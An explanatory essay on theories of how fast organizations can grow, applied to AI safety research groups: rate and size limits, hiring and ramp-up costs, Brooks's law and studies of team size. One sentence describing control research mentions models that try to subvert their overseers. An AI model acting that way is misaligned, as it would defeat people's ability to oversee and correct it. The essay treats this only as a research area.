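# Absorptive capacity, span of control and Brooks's law: theories of how fast organizations can grow, applied to AI safety research groups

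## What a growth limit is, and the organizations in question

Organizations that can afford more staff often cannot use them straight away, and sometimes cannot use them at all. Economists, management scholars and software engineers have all tried to explain why, mostly without reading one another, and their explanations go by several names. Absorptive capacity originally meant a firm's ability to recognize, assimilate and apply outside knowledge. Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. Brooks's law, named after the software engineer Frederick Brooks, is the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

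AI safety research groups, many of them small and dependent on philanthropic grants, are a fairly clean example of the problem these theories address. They have plenty of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a survey of the field's hiring written in spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish the field's research fellowships (short training programmes with a mentor) that year, and many of those programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Money is often available too. Yet groups with both still turn people away. When MATS Research, which runs one of the larger fellowships, interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, they repeatedly cited a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers.

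### Rate, size and deadline

A director who tells a funder "we can't take anyone else" might mean that the group has taken on as many people as it can this year. She might mean that a bigger group would work worse, however slowly it grew. Or she might mean that nobody who starts now will be useful before the work is due. People often confuse these claims, although the remedies differ.

A rate limit restricts how much an organization can grow in a given period. A riding school with four instructors can start perhaps eight beginners a term, because each beginner needs someone walking beside the horse. By the next term those eight can ride alone, and the school can start eight more. This limit doesn't stop the school from eventually having two hundred riders. The economist Edith Penrose made the classic argument for a rate limit on firms in 1959. New managers become useful by working alongside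 experienced ones, who are scarce, so fast growth in one period slows growth in the next (the Penrose effect). Other theories about the rate of growth concern ramp-up time (the time a new hire takes to reach full productivity) and adjustment costs (the output an organization loses because it is changing size).

The survey *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that growing faster might have lowered quality at two of the field's funders, though it cautions that neither has said so. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, tripled over the same period.

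A size limit is a limit on how large an organization can usefully become, however slowly it grows. Span of control is one such limit, since a manager with thirty direct reports has to supervise all thirty whether they joined together or over several years. Communication overhead, the working time people spend keeping one another informed and coordinated, is another. The economist Oliver Williamson added one for organizations with many layers of management, where instructions and information lose some of their content at each layer. Reorganizing may ease a size limit, though waiting does not. Theories of knowledge hierarchies describe one way to reorganize, in which workers solve routine problems and pass the rest up to experts.

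A deadline creates a separate limit on growth. If a friend arrives to help with a house move half an hour before the van leaves, they have to ask where everything goes, and the people who know have to stop carrying boxes to answer. The same friend would have been welcome the day before. Brooks's law is a claim about adding people this close to a deadline, so a manager can learn very little from it about how many people the company should employ in five years.

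Two of the literatures are harder to classify as describing a limit on rate or on size. Stage models of growth describe a series of crises that a company faces as it grows and ages. These crises resemble size limits, but the company is supposed to get past each one. The term "absorptive capacity" has acquired three meanings, and funders who use it may mean either a rate or a size.

It would therefore be a mistake to cite Brooks's law as a reason for keeping an open-ended research programme at ten people. Many AI safety researchers, however, think they are working to a deadline, because they expect much more powerful systems within a few years and want certain problems solved first. A deadline reduces the value of a hire even if nothing about the organization changes. Suppose a new researcher makes no net contribution in the first year. The group gets nine years of output from the hire if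 the first ten years matter, but only one year of output if only the first two matter.

### Marginal and average product

Most misreadings of these theories come from confusing average product (total output divided by the number of people) with marginal product (the change in total output from adding one more person). The following example uses made-up numbers for a research group whose output is counted in solid results.

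| People | Total output per year | Average product | Marginal product of the last person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 5.0 | n/a |
| 5 | 24 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 29 | 4.1 | 2 |
| 8 | 30 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 29 | 3.2 | −1 |

Average output per person falls from the fifth person onwards, but total output keeps rising until the eighth. Between those points, members can truthfully complain that the group used to get more done per head, even though it is producing more than ever.

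In general, if *n* people produce *Q* units and the next person adds *m*, the average changes from *Q*/*n* to (*Q* + *m*)/(*n* + 1). The average falls exactly when *m* is less than *Q*/*n*, so a newcomer can lower it while still increasing total output.

Eight people may still be too many, because the money that pays them has other uses. Suppose a funder could get 2.5 units by giving one person's salary and overheads to a different group. The sixth hire is then worth making, because it adds 3 units, but the seventh is not, because it adds only 2. On these numbers, a director who wants the highest average stays at four, a funder comparing uses of money stops at six, and a director who cares only about the group's total goes to eight.

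Marginal product is also easy to measure wrongly. It includes any output that the people already there lose by having a new colleague. The eighth person in the table might produce four units under her own name while the other seven together produce three fewer because of the extra meetings and reviewing, so the group gains only one unit. The opposite error is to blame size for a falling average when the group's output per head fell because it hired its strongest applicants first. Comparing output per head in large and small groups cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of hiring order without more information.

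Marginal product also changes over time. A hire might subtract one unit in the first year and add three in every later year. Rate limits come from the first-year loss, and size limits from how much the person adds once settled. Brooks's law is the strong claim that hiring reduces total output by the deadline. Much of the writing on communication overhead supports only the milder claim that hiring reduces average output per person.

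### What AI safety research organizations do

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research's annual map of technical work, lists dozens of separate research agendas. Some researchers study which internal components of trained models produce which behaviour (interpretability). Others build tests for dangerous capabilities or deception (evaluations), or work out how to get useful labour from a model while assuming it is trying to subvert its overseers (control). A smaller number study idealized agents mathematically. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter found invented titles in the entry on their own group's work, so the map is a better guide to the field's variety than to any single entry. Separate organizations work on policy and governance.

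Technical safety researchers work at AI companies, universities, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent organizations. The independent nonprofits most need a theory of growth because they have no parent institution to lend them managers.

In such a group, a research lead is an experienced researcher who sets direction for others and supervises their work. The lead decides which question to work on for the next six months, reduces it to an experiment that a less experienced colleague can finish, and notices when an exciting result is caused by a bug. MATS Research calls the underlying skill "research taste" and describes it as essential and elusive. In a small nonprofit, the lead often also writes grant applications and interviews candidates, which is one reason why explanations of slow growth so often mention the lead's limited time.

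Grants, rather than sales, pay for most of this work. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and probably well over half of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Other funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. A group can raise money well before it has staff. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* (August 2026) describes a new nonprofit, Sampura Research, that had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, before one of its two founders had joined.

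Grant funding also removes a signal that most theories of the firm take for granted, the eventual fall in profits when a company hires too many people. A nonprofit that gives its findings away has no revenue from which to estimate how much another researcher adds, so its director and funders have to judge that for themselves.

### Why researchers call the field preparadigmatic

Judging is harder because researchers do not agree on what good work looks like. They often describe the field as preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm was roughly an approach that had won over a scientific community by solving problems its members already cared about. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by the agent theory research group Dovetail, explains the term as the absence of a generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds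 that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* goes further and reports that even the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, has no universally accepted description.

Even specialists in AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues work on the field's central problem. In June 2026, *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety, claimed that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. One researcher who replied put the number doing direct alignment work at "probably a few hundred people", and thought it a stretch to exclude incremental work on present-day models. Others questioned whether particular methods counted as direct alignment work.

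The label fits some parts of the field better than others. Much empirical work on current models has shared tools and clear standards, and a new researcher there can learn a lot from published papers. Elsewhere, a newcomer has to learn the standards from someone who already knows them, usually a research lead. If that is right, supervision should take more of a lead's time in this field than in a settled one, though this is a plausible inference rather than a measured result.

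### How many people and organizations

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that the field still lacks a reliable headcount for 2026. The most complete public tally, from September 2025, gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research at about 70 organizations and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy at 45. The compiler searched for organizations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

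The total is probably too low, because it omits researchers who do relevant work at institutions that don't call themselves AI safety organizations, and it appears to undercount the companies badly. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column of March 2026, reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai found 119 at Anthropic, where the September tally has 40, so the count can evidently vary by a factor of three depending on who is considered an AI safety researcher. Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows and people with generic job titles, but three of the four companies still called its figures too low.

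The spread of sizes matters more than the total when studying growth limits, and the tally is more useful for the spread. Its technical list averages about nine people per organization, but a few large ones pull that figure up, and the median is five. Only eight entries have 20 people or more, including the UK government's institute and teams inside Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The published table gives a single headcount for each organization, so it doesn't show how fast any of them grew.

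### An invented organization of twenty people

To compare the limits in the same units, we can use a hypothetical nonprofit with 4 research leads and 16 researchers, which is large by the standards of the tally. Each researcher needs 0.15 of a lead's year in continuing supervision, or about three quarters of a day each week. Each new hire needs a further 0.25 of a lead's year during the first year, for a total of 0.40, or two days a week. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

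Supervising the 16 researchers takes 16 × 0.15 = 2.4 of the 4 lead-years available, which leaves 1.6 for everything else the leads do, including their own research. If they gave all of that time to newcomers, the organization could take on 1.6 ÷ 0.40 = 4 researchers in a year, which is a rate limit. However slowly it grew, the organization would also have a size limit with the same four leads, because continuing supervision would use up all their time at 26 researchers (4 ÷ 0.15, rounded down).

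Both figures depend on how much time the leads keep for their own research. If each lead reserves a quarter of the year for it, 3 lead-years remain for supervision. Existing supervision takes 2.4 of these, leaving 0.6, which is enough for one new hire but not two, and the size limit falls to 20 researchers. The example also assumes that hires start at the beginning of the year and are equally able, that nobody leaves, that researchers cannot supervise one another, and that no researcher becomes a lead. The last assumption is the least realistic, and a fifth lead would add a whole lead-year.

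## What a new hire costs before becoming productive

In the invented organization of twenty people, each newcomer takes up a quarter of a lead's year, on top of continuing supervision. The organization also has to find the person, pay them while they learn, and correct their mistakes. All of this determines how long a hire has to stay before the group gains anything.

### Recruiting, learning, teaching and mistakes

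Some of the best data on hiring costs come from Switzerland and Germany, where surveys ask employers what it cost to take on workers with a vocational qualification. Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, split the cost of a hire, *C*, into three parts:

*C* = *s* + *a* + *r*

Here *s* is the search cost, *a* is the adaptation cost (mainly wages for output the newcomer doesn't yet produce) and *r* is the disruption cost (the working time colleagues lose by helping). The total is about a quarter of a year's salary in Switzerland and a third in Germany.

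Search costs include advertising, agency fees and the hours that staff spend on recruitment. Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018), in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, found that the average Swiss hire costs about 16 weeks of wages, of which search accounts for 21%, or a little over three weeks. Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012), in *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, found that a rise of one percentage point in unemployment cut average hiring costs by more than 5%, and that costs generally rise with the skill a job requires. Research groups probably spend more than most employers on vetting, because their leads are best able to judge a candidate's work.

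The newcomer's low early output and formal training together make up 53% of the Swiss total, about eight and a half weeks of wages. To estimate the lost output, Aepli and colleagues multiply the length of the adaptation period by the average shortfall in productivity and the daily wage. If someone starts at 60% of a colleague's productivity and rises steadily to 100% over four months, the average shortfall is 20%, and the loss is 0.8 of a month's pay. Employers estimate both the length of the period and the shortfall, so the result depends on how well a manager can judge what "60% productive" means.

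Software companies can observe ramp-up more directly, because their systems log every change to the code. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues compared new developers in eight Microsoft product groups with the median existing employee. The newcomers caught up first on the number of changes submitted, then on lines changed, and last on files changed, which requires a broader understanding of the product. The paper omits the durations for confidentiality. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) later wrote that new hires often take several weeks to match existing employees.

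Drawing on their earlier research, Zhou and Mockus (2014) report in *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data* that a developer takes three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project. This figure is very different from the previous one, but the two are compatible because a newcomer can submit as many changes as anyone else by fixing small bugs, long before colleagues would trust them with the core of the system. Both teams measured only the newcomer, so neither study shows what the newcomer's colleagues lost in the meantime.

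Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser found that informal instruction by colleagues accounts for 26% of Swiss hiring costs, or about four weeks of wages. Blatter and colleagues put average hiring costs at 10 to 17 weeks of wages, depending on firm size, and Muehlemann, in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, reports a little over 8 weeks. Both say their figures cover recruitment and adaptation, but neither headline figure separates out colleagues' time. In *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024), software professionals responsible for onboarding named the time and staff needed to pass on knowledge as a major challenge, but the study didn't quantify it.

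The formula has no separate term for repairing early mistakes, which might be the largest cost in some kinds of research. The closest evidence comes from a hospital study, *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, in which Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014) followed 907,993 patients through 151 nursing units in 76 US veterans' hospitals. They compared how long patients stayed with how long their diagnoses predicted they would stay. Errors and delays in care both lengthen a stay, so this measures the whole team's work.

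When a new nurse had joined in the previous month and no experienced nurse had left, patients stayed about 0.8% longer, or a little over an hour on an average stay of six days. The estimate controls for nursing hours and average experience on the unit, so it measures disruption beyond the effect of the newcomer's inexperience. It cannot separate the newcomer's errors from the time colleagues spent helping. It also leaves out the benefit of the hours an extra nurse adds, so it is not the nurse's marginal product. By the paper's estimates, about 13 more minutes of registered nursing per patient per day would cancel the effect.

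### General skill and specific knowledge

How long a new hire takes to become productive depends partly on what they already know. An applicant can have plenty of general skills that are useful to many employers, such as statistics or programming, but almost none of the specific knowledge that is useful only within the group, such as where it keeps its data, why it abandoned last year's method, and which colleague understands the training code.

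Two studies of nurses agree that knowledge of the workplace matters but disagree about how local that knowledge is. Bartel and colleagues found that one more year of average experience on the unit was associated with patient stays about 1.3% shorter. Neither experience elsewhere in the hospital nor total years in nursing had a detectable effect. Extra hours from agency nurses, who were qualified but did not know the unit, did not shorten stays. However, *Team Composition and the Returns to Human Capital*, by Kelly, Propper and Zaranko, found that shortages of nurses with more general skill and more knowledge of the organization raised patient mortality, while experience with a particular team or location had no clear benefit.

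The evidence from software is also mixed. At Microsoft, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) found that hires with previous experience took about 20% longer than beginners to submit their first change, and 22% longer to match existing staff on files changed, perhaps because they received harder assignments. However, interviews in *Please Turn Your Cameras On* (2020), a study of remote onboarding, suggest that people arriving from other companies may submit code in their first week, whereas new hires often take a few weeks. In the Microsoft study, former interns started better than other hires because they already had some of the specific knowledge, though their advantage shrank with time.

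The distinction also affects who should pay for training. Aepli and colleagues summarise the economist Gary Becker's argument that in a competitive labour market workers pay for general training, usually by accepting lower wages, because they keep the benefit when they move. An employer has more reason to pay for specific knowledge. If a researcher moves from one AI safety group to another, the first group loses everything it taught them, but the field, and a funder who supports both groups, lose only the specific part. Fellowships can teach general skills but not much about a future employer.

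### When a hire repays the loss

Suppose the invented organization hires a researcher whose output rises evenly from zero to full over six months. A lead spends half their time on the new hire in months 1 to 3, a quarter in months 4 to 6 and an eighth in months 7 to 12. This totals three months, the 0.25 of a year assumed earlier. Suppose a lead's time is worth twice a researcher's. The unit is a researcher-month, the output of one fully productive researcher in a month. Every input is an assumption.

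| Month | Hire's output | Value of lead's time | Net output | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.00 | −0.58 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.50 | +0.08 | −2.17 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 | −1.92 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.50 | +0.42 | −1.50 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.00 |

Net output turns positive in month 4, but by then the group is 2.25 researcher-months behind where it would have been without the hire. It makes up the loss at the end of month 8, two months after the hire reaches full productivity, so ramp-up time alone understates how long the group takes to break even.

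The answer depends considerably on the assumptions. Each row of the table below changes one assumption in the base case, and the last column gives the total for a hire who leaves after exactly a year.

| Change to the base case | When the loss is repaid | Total after one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | End of month 8 | +3.0 |
| Ramp-up takes twelve months, with the same teaching | End of month 12 | 0.0 |
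| Ramp-up and teaching both take twice as long | End of month 16 | −3.0 |
| Leads also spend half a month on recruiting | Month 10 | +2.0 |
| Continuing supervision (0.15 of a lead's year) also counts | Month 13 | −0.6 |

The totals leave out salary. In the base case, a group that refilled the post every January would get three months of net output from each year's pay. With a twelve-month ramp-up, it would get no net output, even though each departing researcher would have produced six researcher-months of work. A mistake that makes a colleague spend a month repeating experiments has the same effect as the recruiting row.

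Most of the loss in the base case comes from the lead's time, which is worth six researcher-months, or about 26 weeks. That is roughly six times what Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser found for informal instruction in Swiss firms. If the Swiss figure applied and all the instruction fell in the first few months, the hire would break even in month 4. The higher figure may be right, because Swiss skilled workers arrive with training in a recognised occupation and AI safety researchers often don't. Nobody seems to have measured it, and a group would learn more about its own break-even point from a few months of leads' timesheets than from any of these surveys.

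### AI assistants and ramp-up time

A newcomer in 2026 can ask an AI model many questions that would once have gone to a colleague. This should shorten ramp-up, and some developers report that it does. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted programming, eight participants said they valued assistants for learning and onboarding. Two of them used AI only to orient themselves in unfamiliar technology, then wrote the new code by hand. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 42 of 57 practitioners said assistants had transformed their development process, partly by making new languages easier to try.

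These benefits mostly concern general skill. The same enterprise study warns that generated code may ignore the codebase's standard practices, a problem newcomers can't yet spot. *LACY* (2026), a paper on guided tours of code, cites a study in which experienced contributors using AI tools gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, compared with 48% for less experienced participants. *LACY* suggests that the tools help people who already understand a codebase more than those who need to learn it. It also points out that most onboarding assistants respond only to questions, and a newcomer may not know what to ask.

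None of these studies measured how long new hires took to ramp up with and without AI, or how much of their colleagues' time the tools saved. The savings in colleagues' time may matter more. In the base case, the group would break even at the end of month 6 if an assistant halved ramp-up to three months and the lead's teaching stayed the same, but during month 5 if it halved the lead's teaching and ramp-up stayed at six months. Coding assistants have improved quickly, so surveys of their users go out of date within months.

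### Whether research ramp-up resembles software ramp-up

Like a new software developer, a researcher who joins an interpretability or evaluations group has to learn a codebase, get access to computers and find out who maintains what. The Microsoft findings should carry over reasonably well to this part of the job. Developers surveyed there named poor documentation as an obstacle and a mentor as a help, and the same is probably true at a safety nonprofit.

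The rest of the job has no measure comparable to the median employee's change count. A new researcher might run many experiments in the first month and learn only in the sixth that the experiments were testing the wrong thing. Research output is also uneven, so the smooth rise in the break-even case is a simplification, and a director may have little idea at month 4 whether a hire is on schedule. The three-year estimate from Zhou and Mockus seems the better guide to this part of the job, because choosing a research question is more like a central task than a small fix. Zhou and Mockus caution, though, that such findings often vary between projects.

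The learning is probably even slower where the research is preparadigmatic, but leads need not do all the teaching. Developers told Rastogi and colleagues that employees who had recently ramped up did the most to speed up newer arrivals. If researchers in the invented organization took over half of the extra teaching, each hire would need 0.275 of a lead's year instead of 0.40, and the leads' spare 1.6 years would be enough for five hires instead of four. Recent hires could certainly explain the code and the data, but it is much less certain that they could pass on a lead's judgement about which questions are worth six months of work.

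## Communication overhead and Brooks's law

Teaching is only part of the work of adding a new colleague to a group. People working on the same problem also have to tell the newcomer what they are doing, and someone has to find work the newcomer can take over. Frederick Brooks accounted for all of this work in a rule about late software projects.

Brooks managed the development of the operating system OS/360 at IBM in the mid-1960s. It came out late and cost several times the estimate, and Brooks (1975) tried to explain why in *The Mythical Man-Month*. He called the book "essentially a personal view" and compared his conclusions with those of other managers of very large projects, so his evidence comes from projects much larger than a group of twenty people.

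### The law and its parts

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks prefaced it with "Oversimplifying outrageously", and the chapter it comes from in *The Mythical Man-Month* makes a more careful argument. He objected to the man-month, a unit of work that treats people and months as interchangeable, as though twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. He wrote that this works for picking cotton because the pickers don't need to communicate.

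Writers usually give three reasons why adding people to a software project doesn't shorten it proportionally. First, new people need training, and the total ramp-up time rises in proportion to their number. Second, people working on connected parts of a program have to coordinate, and the number of connections rises faster than the number of people. Third, some tasks can't be divided because each step depends on the one before, and Brooks gave debugging as an example.

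Gren (2019), in *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law*, adds a psychological explanation. When someone joins, the whole group has to work out again who does what, how to handle disagreement and what its goals are, and a team under time pressure may not manage this before the deadline. Gren bases this argument on research into how groups develop and doesn't test it on late projects. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, describes a similar problem when companies moved a project from one laboratory to another. He recalls perhaps half a dozen such moves, none of them successful. Each time the new team in effect started over, even with good documentation and some of the original staff.

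### A project that slips in its first month

Brooks illustrated the law with a task that a manager estimates at 12 person-months and gives to three people for four months, with a milestone due at the end of each month. The team takes two months to reach the first milestone. If the manager underestimated only that part, 9 person-months of work remain, and the three people would finish at the end of month 5. Finishing on time would take 4.5 people for the remaining two months, so the manager adds two people.

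One of the three experienced people then spends month 3 training the newcomers. The other two complete 2 person-months of work, which leaves 7. All five work in month 4 and complete 5 more, which leaves 2. If training were the only overhead, they would finish 0.4 of the way through month 5. They would still be late, but would finish about two and a half weeks sooner than the original three would have.

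The rest of the argument depends on reorganization. The team has to redivide the task among five people instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks doesn't put a number on this loss, but he concludes that the project ends up "just as late as if no one had been added". That would require a loss of exactly 3 person-months (five people for 0.6 of a month), or a quarter of the original task. Only a bigger loss would make the project later, so even his own example doesn't show that adding people delays a late project further.

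The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose *k* people join when the original team would need another *R* months by itself. Let *L* be the person-months that the change uses up, counting both the newcomers' unproductive time and the time their colleagues lose. By the original finishing date, the newcomers will have put in *kR* person-months, so the project finishes sooner only if

*kR* > *L*

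In Brooks's example, *kR* is 2 × 3 = 6, and training takes 3 of the 6 person-months the team can spare. For the new researcher in the invented organization, who made up for the group's loss at the end of month 8, *k* = 1 and *L* = 8.

Brooks also considered the case where the manager underestimated every part of the task by the same factor. Then 18 person-months remain, the original three people need six more months, and finishing on time requires nine people. He left the calculation for six newcomers "as an exercise for the reader", but had no doubt that they would make the project later. That conclusion doesn't obviously follow. Here *kR* is 6 × 6 = 36 person-months. If all three experienced people spend a month on training, this uses up 9 person-months, including the newcomers' own time. For the project to finish later, reorganization and extra communication would have to use up another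 27, which is more than the 24 person-months that the whole task now requires.

Brooks's conclusion is much more plausible if people cannot do the remaining work in parallel. The condition above assumes that trained newcomers always have something useful to do, but if one fault hides the next, six extra programmers mostly wait. Brooks wrote that a project's number of independent subtasks sets the maximum number of people who can work on it. For a project like this one, that limit may matter more than training or communication.

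### Simulating a late project

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick published a much more detailed model in *Software Project Dynamics* (1991). It is a system dynamics model, which tracks quantities that accumulate and the rates at which they change. People move from newly hired to experienced and eventually leave. Tasks move from waiting to finished to tested, and some come back because they contain errors. These flows affect one another. Experienced staff slow down while they train newcomers, larger teams spend more time communicating, and managers hire more people when they see the schedule slipping. In their simulations, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later.

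A much simpler model shows how both can be true. Suppose three people have a task of 36 person-months, which would take them a year. Two more people join at some point. They produce nothing for two months, during which one experienced person trains them full-time, and dividing up the work again takes another 2 person-months. All these numbers are assumptions.

| When two people join | Project finishes after | Person-months paid for |
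|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.0 months | 36 |
| End of month 2 | 9.6 months | 44 |
| End of month 5 | 10.8 months | 44 |
| End of month 8 | 12.0 months | 44 |
| End of month 10 | 12.8 months | 44 |

Bringing in the newcomers adds 8 person-months of effort no matter when they arrive, because the team has to train them and divide up the work. Their start date affects only whether enough time remains to recover those 8 person-months. Two people need four months to do that, so they break even if they join at the end of month 8. If dividing up the work took 5 person-months instead of 2, they would have to join by the middle of month 7 to break even. A manager who cares mainly about the delivery date might accept the extra 8 person-months in month 2, but one with a fixed budget would not.

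Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) also used system dynamics to study the law. Gren reports that, in their results, adding people early enough put the project back on schedule. Theirs was the only scientific article on the law that Gren could find, although the claim had been in circulation for more than forty years. Simulations are a fairly weak test, because the results follow from how much the modellers assume new people slow the work.

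### Later than what?

Applying the condition *kR* > *L* requires knowing how much time the project really needs, and McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, argued that managers usually don't know this. He described a project with a twelve-month schedule. In month 11 the manager adds two people and moves the release to month 14, and the team delivers in month 16 with several features missing. The developers blame Brooks's law, but the schedule they missed was a guess. Nobody knows when the original team would have finished, and if it would have taken until month 18, the added people helped.

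Project Times' *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later* cites a study of past software projects from a database kept by QSM, a firm that sells estimation tools. In the study, large projects (more than 50,000 lines of code) had only a 19% chance of meeting their planned schedules. QSM benefits commercially if people believe planning is difficult, and the figure concerns schedules rather than staffing. But if most large projects miss their schedules anyway, a late delivery is poor evidence that the people who joined last caused the delay.

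McConnell concluded that managers of chaotic projects should add staff, because a project that seems three weeks from completion is often six months away. He also called the month of training in Brooks's example "absurdly conservative", since three people could hardly have produced enough in two months to need a month's explanation. This second objection is weaker, because newcomers have to learn the technology and the goals as well as the existing code, which often took weeks even at Microsoft. McConnell accepted that every project eventually reaches a point after which extra people do harm, and disagreed with Brooks mainly about how late that point comes. In 1995, Brooks still defended the law as the "best zeroth order approximation to the truth".

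The value of *L* also depends on who joins and how. Gren quotes the software writer Scott Berkun, who would consider adding a programmer late if they already knew the code and were friends with half the team. A critic in *Communications of the ACM* calls the law "only valid as a description of bad project management", arguing that disaster follows when managers add people without reorganizing to accommodate them. That seems too dismissive, since reorganizing is itself one of the costs in Brooks's example.

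### Counting pairs

Brooks used a simple formula for communication. Each of *n* people can form a pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Three people form 3 pairs, and four form 6. If the hypothetical organization grew from 20 people to 26, a 30% increase, the number of pairs would rise from 190 to 325, a 71% increase. Brooks added that meetings of three or more people increase the overhead further. V. A. Graicunas had already included such groups when he counted a manager's relationships.

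A rising number of pairs matters only if each pair takes time. Suppose everyone spends 2% of the working week, or 48 minutes out of 40 hours, keeping up with each person they work with. In a group where everyone works with everyone, each member has 1 − 0.02(*n* − 1) of the week left, so total output, in units of one person's uninterrupted work, is

*Q* = *n*[1 − 0.02(*n* − 1)]

Twenty people produce 12.4 units of work and twenty-six produce 13.0, so six more salaries add only 0.6 units. With twenty-six people, everyone spends half the week on coordination, and a twenty-seventh would reduce total output, which limits the group's useful size to twenty-six.

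Few groups of 26 work like this, though. If the twenty people form four teams of five, each with a lead and four researchers, every team has 10 pairs. The four leads also confer with one another, which adds 6 pairs, for a total of 4 × 10 + 6 = 46 instead of 190. At the same assumed 48 minutes per pair, each researcher spends 8% of the week on coordination and each lead 14%, and the organization produces about 18.2 units. Adding six researchers, making two teams of seven and two of six, raises the number of pairs to 78 and output to about 22.9 units.

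The quadratic coordination burden therefore depends on how the organization is structured. If teams stay at five people, the number of pairs within teams rises only in proportion to staff. The number of pairs among team leads still rises quadratically, but it is much smaller. A hundred people in twenty such teams would have 390 pairs, compared with 4,950 if everyone dealt with everyone. When Brooks introduced the formula, he made it conditional on each part of the task needing separate coordination with every other part.

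For OS/360, Brooks wanted all programmers to see the whole design, so each had a copy of a project workbook that grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers work best when they cannot see inside modules they didn't write and need to know only how the modules connect. Brooks dismissed this in 1975 as a "recipe for disaster", but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right.

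Dividing people into teams reduces the number of pairs who need to communicate, but the full reduction depends on researchers in different teams never needing to talk, or on the leads passing on everything that matters. If two teams depend on the same training code, their members will either talk directly, which brings back some of the pairs, or find out too late that they have made incompatible changes. The division also leaves the leads with less time, because they have to handle the communication between teams.

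### The dispute over open-source teams

Open-source software projects keep a public record of every change, so researchers can compare output per person in thousands of teams. In 2014, Sornette and colleagues reported that output per person rose as teams grew. Many had expected the reverse, known as the Ringelmann effect after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that individuals produced less as their group grew. Scholtes and colleagues challenged the 2014 finding in 2016.

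*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2019) describes both studies. Scholtes and colleagues followed 58 popular GitHub projects, each with more than 50 active developers. They measured how much text changed each week and counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. A team twice as large changed about 22% less text per active developer and about 45% less per team member, counting those who did nothing that week.

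Sornette and colleagues chose 164 projects at random, most of them small, and counted the commits (saved changes) and active developers in each five-day window. Output was superlinear, with twice as many active developers making about two and a half times as many commits on average. The advantage shrank as projects grew, and it disappeared once more than 30 to 50 people were active in the same window.

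Maillart and Sornette suggest two explanations for why larger groups produce more per head. One person's change may prompt others to contribute, or a larger group may be more likely to include one of the rare people who do most of the work. If the second explanation is right, hiring ordinary contributors would not raise output per head the way finding an exceptional one does. Another possibility is that more people contribute, and each does more, during busy weeks such as those before a release.

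In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the matter with a better sample. They drew 201 projects from ten size bands, ranging from two developers to more than a thousand, and divided each project's history into 42-week periods. They compared team size with eight measures of output per member, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code. Doubling team size was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in output per member, controlling for the number of colleagues whose code each developer edits and the share of edits made to other people's code. Without those controls, their figures imply a fall of about 13% to 21%.

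Team size alone explained at most 11% of the variation in any of the eight measures, and output per member in small teams varied by a factor of around ten thousand. The pattern of collaboration explained much more. Output per member was higher in teams whose members edited the code of more colleagues, but lower in teams whose members made a larger share of their edits to other people's code. This fits Parnas's advice fairly well, though it doesn't prove that reorganizing a team would raise its output.

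Both sides had attributed much of their disagreement to the choice of projects. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each side's method to the other's projects. The results depended more on the method than on the projects. Scholtes's method showed falling output per person in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's set, and Sornette's method showed the opposite in 55 of 58 projects from Scholtes's.

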